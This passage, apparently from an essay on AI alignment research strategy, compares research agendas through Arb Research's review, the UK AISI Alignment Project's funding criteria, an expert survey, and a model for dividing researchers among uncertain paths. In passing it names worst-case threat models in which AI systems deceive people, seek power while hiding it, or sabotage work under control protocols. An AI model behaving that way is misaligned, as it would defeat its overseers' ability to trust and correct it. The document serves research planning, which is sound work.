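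Researchers can also get quick feedback without a benchmark. Christiano's worst-case method, described earlier, produces no score, but it lets researchers reject a proposed algorithm as soon as someone thinks of a plausible way the algorithm could fail. Wentworth's theory of abstraction may take many years to complete, but he can already test whether networks of different designs represent the physical world in similar ways. A slow project is much easier to trust if its researchers can name a result they might see within a few months that would make them abandon it.

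## How funders and experts compare agendas

No single test can rank the alignment agendas that a funder must compare when deciding which additional team to pay for. For example, a mathematical theory of agents and a filter against jailbreaks produce different kinds of evidence, years apart. Funders rely on lists of who is doing what, written criteria and expert opinion. There is also a mathematical argument about how to divide researchers among several research paths when nobody knows which one is right.

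### A list of seventy agendas

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety* (2025), by the consultancy Arb Research, covers about 70 agendas. Most entries state a theory of change. Many also name critics and funders, and estimate how many people work on the agenda full-time. The compilers call the review shallow because they aren't specialists in most of its subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

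According to *Methodology*, the review's compilers collected every preprint from the year to November 2025 that mentioned AI alignment, AI safety or steerability in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and a year of forum posts. A language model sorted the roughly 3,000 links, but it missed things, so the compilers went through them again by hand and kept about 800. They left out policy, misuse and anything that wasn't public. They also admit that the review mostly covers problems clear enough to write a paper about, so it probably undercounts new and half-formed ideas.

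The table shows seven entries, with the reasoning shortened.

| Agenda | How it is supposed to help | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Keep correcting models' outputs through training | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out a network's algorithms, then predict its behaviour in new situations | 100–200 |
| Safeguards | Surround a possibly unsafe model with filters and monitors | More than 100 |
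| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read the reasoning a model writes down and catch bad plans early | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work out of a model that may be trying to sabotage it | 5–50 |
| Neglected approaches | Look for overlooked ideas that improve both alignment and capabilities | 15 |
| Hyperstition studies | Change the stories about AI in training data, since models may imitate them | 1–10 |

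Iterative alignment has by far the most people, and AI companies fund most of them. Its theory of change is largely a list of assumptions, such as that AI improves smoothly and that models can't deceive people well at the first attempt. The review labels each agenda by how hard alignment would have to be for the work to matter. It labels iterative alignment as work for the average case, and control and reverse engineering as work for the worst case, in which models seek power and hide it. The 500 people working on iterative alignment are therefore little reassurance to a donor who worries about the worst case.

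The estimates are rough, and the one for control spans a factor of ten. Eleven of the interpretability entries add up to between 360 and 830 people, but the real number is probably lower because the same person can appear under several agendas.

The theories of change also vary in how much they cover who would use the results. The entry on sparse coding, which splits a model's internal activity into simpler parts, goes straight from finding those parts to identifying deception, without mentioning who would act on the discovery. The entry on AI tools that explain other AI systems includes getting invited to improve companies' processes, according to Arb Research. Most entries describe what a result would do if somebody used it, but say much less about whether anybody would, or what would happen otherwise.

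### How the Alignment Project chose

In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, and had to choose between proposals at least as varied as these. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) lists five criteria. The last column matches each criterion to the nearest link in the chain of probabilities from the first section.

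| Criterion | What assessors ask | Nearest link |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Does the project address a well-defined problem that the fund cares about? | S, still relevant later |
| Feasible | Can the plan succeed with the time and money requested? | R, finding the result |
| Innovative | Does it go beyond small improvements to existing work? | D, making a difference |
| Actionable | Does it have concrete outputs and a route to people who could use them? | A, adoption |
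| Likely to deliver | Does the team have the skills, the record and a sensible budget? | R, finding the result |

The match is imperfect in two ways. A proposal can fit the fund's present priorities but produce a technique that fails on later systems. A new idea may also make little difference if another team is about to try it, while an unoriginal project that checks a doubtful result might be very valuable.

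Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks with a Research Sponsor, an adviser who helped them refine their theory of change, plan and costs. A panel that didn't include the sponsors judged the full proposals, and each funder in the coalition behind the project could also apply its own criteria.

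About seven in eight applications failed at the first stage, before any applicant had received this help. More than half of the shortlisted ones then succeeded. Most of the selection therefore depended on short statements, and AISI could easily have rejected a good project because its purpose was badly explained. AISI could hardly have given 800 applicants four weeks each, but it could ask every applicant for a few sentences on who would use the result and what those people would do without it.

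Working on the theory of change might reveal a missing step early enough to change the project, but it might also just teach applicants to describe the same project in terms the funder likes. AISI could tell these apart by keeping the first and final versions and checking how often the experiments changed as well as the wording. At the end of each project, AISI reviews whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes, but a team could achieve those after spending three years on the wrong research direction.

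The funded projects are diverse. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which they hope would let developers steer training towards safer models. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the total awarded at more than £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

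In February 2026, AISI expected to open applications for a second round that summer. By August, it thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it planned other academic grants. It had not committed to a second round, so unsuccessful applicants had no date to reapply.

### What 53 experts recommended

A funder could instead ask experts to rank the options. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, about half of them academics. They chose the subjects they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (over 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage).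 The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. The table shows the top six and four others relevant to earlier sections, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
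|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
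| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 59 | Embedded agency (part of agent foundations) | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| 60 | Analysing features and circuits in networks | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had answered "neutral" (a 3), that area would have come sixth. The area that did come sixth is better supported, because 16 people rated it and mostly agreed.

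The amount of disagreement among the experts is at least as informative as the ranking. Ratings typically differed from the average by about half a point for detecting hidden abilities, but by about 1.7 points for building verifiable and robust AI architectures, which is very large on a five-point scale. The analysis of circuits had the second-largest disagreement, while the experts largely agreed that validating and applying interpretability was worthwhile. The average of 3.4 for circuits could easily come from a split between people who consider the work vital and people who consider it useless. A funder who reads only the ranking would treat the subject as mediocre, but it would be more useful to find out what the two sides disagree about.

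The wording of the questions also favours some kinds of research. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that few theoretical projects show measurable progress within two years. They separately list areas that experts considered important but hard to advance on that timescale, such as controlling access to models (4.75 for importance, 2.75 for tractability). Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* reports a similar pattern in security work, where many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

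The importance question has experts assume that somebody will implement the solution. This assumption favors tests for dangerous abilities, which took several of the top places, because such tests reduce risk only if companies or regulators act on the results. The harm threshold is also low, so research that might prevent 200 deaths and research that might prevent human extinction can both score 5.

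O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable, as we would expect from people rating their own subjects. The 29 areas with too few ratings include tests of how far AI can automate AI research, which many people would now rank near the top.

### Dividing people among uncertain paths

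The hundredth researcher on a path usually adds less than the first. It can therefore be better for a funder to support several paths, including some that will probably fail, than to start at the top of a ranking and work down until the money runs out.

Suppose exactly one of several paths is the right one. Path *i* has a probability pᵢ of being right, and xᵢ researchers work on it. Under the logarithmic returns of the third section, the overall chance of success rises with the sum of pᵢ × log(xᵢ), and one more researcher on path *i* adds an amount proportional to

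pᵢ/xᵢ

If pᵢ/xᵢ is higher on one path than on another, moving a researcher to that path helps. The best division therefore makes pᵢ/xᵢ equal on every path, which happens when each path's share of the researchers equals its chance of being right. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Path | Chance of being right | Researchers now | Best division of 100 | Relative value of the next researcher |
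|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 90 | 60 | 0.0067 |
| Y | 30% | 8 | 30 | 0.0375 |
| Z | 10% | 2 | 10 | 0.05 |

The next researcher is worth 7.5 times as much on Z as on X, although X is six times as likely to be right. Someone better suited to X would have to be 7.5 times as productive there as on Z to justify joining it. But Z's advantage over Y is small. Once one person has joined Z, the value of adding another falls to 0.033, so the next recruit should go to Y. If the field kept assigning each recruit to the agenda where they added the most value, Y would gain 37 people and Z 13 before X gained anyone.

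If the inputs are roughly right, reallocating the existing 100 people optimally would raise the chance of success as much as hiring 37 more and dividing them in the present proportions, so the gain is worth pursuing.

### Testing the rule

The estimate of Z's probability matters most and is the hardest to make. At 10 per cent, Z is the best choice for the next researcher. Below 7.5 per cent, Y is better than Z, and below about 1.3 per cent, X is too. Few people can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance from a 10 per cent chance that a research programme is the right one. Y is a much safer recommendation, because X would be better only if Y's probability were below 5.3 per cent, less than a fifth of the estimate.

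The count of researchers can be wrong too. As in Cotton-Barratt's model, the value of another researcher depends on the total work done by the time it is needed, which today's staff numbers predict poorly. If 20 people are going to join Z next year anyway, one more is worth about 0.1/22, or 0.0045, which is less than on X. Arb Research gives a range of 5 to 50 people for control, and the value of the next researcher differs tenfold between the two ends of that range. A funder's estimate of the chance of success also has to cover the same work as her count of people. If she counts only the two people who work on a narrow version of an idea, she must use the chance that this version is right, which is lower than the chance for the idea as a whole.

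There are also paths nobody has listed. Suppose that X, Y and Z all assume that developers will build transformative AI from something like today's language models, and that this assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true. The chances of the three paths then fall to 30, 15 and 5 per cent. Their order stays the same, but under the rule, half of all researchers would now do work that doesn't need the assumption.

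The formula also fails for very small teams. It gives infinite value to the first researcher on an empty path, although some agendas produce nothing until they have engineers, computing power and people to check the results. If Z has two people and needs ten to get started, a third adds nothing, so a funder should pay for eight more or none. If she can pay for only three, she should choose Y.

### Neglected or likely

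AE Studio, a company that pays for its own alignment research, deliberately looks for good ideas that others have neglected. Its fifteen or so staff also help theorists who lack engineers, and build prototypes. They especially look for methods with a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance a developer accepts to make a system safer, so a method with a negative tax makes the system both safer and more capable.

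Suppose that 2 per cent of overlooked ideas are good and that testing each one takes one person three months. Fifteen people could test 60 ideas a year, with a 70 per cent chance that at least one was good. But they would also need to recognise it. If the tests pass every good idea and a tenth of the bad ones, about seven ideas will pass each year, of which only about one will be good on average. Improving the tests would then help more than adding ideas. A good three-month test may not exist for methods that have to work on systems far more capable than today's.

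Companies are likely to look for methods with negative taxes themselves, which reduces the difference an outsider makes. The argument from neglectedness is stronger for work that no company would profit from. The dual-use worries in the sixth section also apply to the search for negative taxes, and Arb Research lists one critique of the approach, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage".

An idea may also be neglected because capable people looked at it and gave up. Suppose an idea has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and researchers neglect 30 per cent of right ideas and 90 per cent of wrong ones. Learning that the idea is neglected lowers its chance of being right to about 3.6 per cent. On path Z, that would make the next researcher worth less than on Y, though still more than on X. A funder should therefore find out why so few people work on a subject. The case for funding it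 is much stronger if people avoid it because they can't publish on it than if three good teams have already tried it.

People who prefer to concentrate on the most likely path can also question the assumption that returns are logarithmic. Returns may diminish more slowly because large groups share tools, train newcomers and catch each other's mistakes. Suppose the value of the next researcher is pᵢ/√xᵢ. The best division of 100 people is then about 78, 20 and 2, so Z already has enough people and X should lose about twelve to Y. If returns didn't diminish at all, everyone should work on X. Nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish in alignment research, and the rate probably varies between agendas.

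Y deserves more people under both formulas with diminishing returns. Z deserves between two and ten people, which is a reason to keep a small team working on it even if most of the field doubts the agenda, much as Dewey recommended for MIRI.
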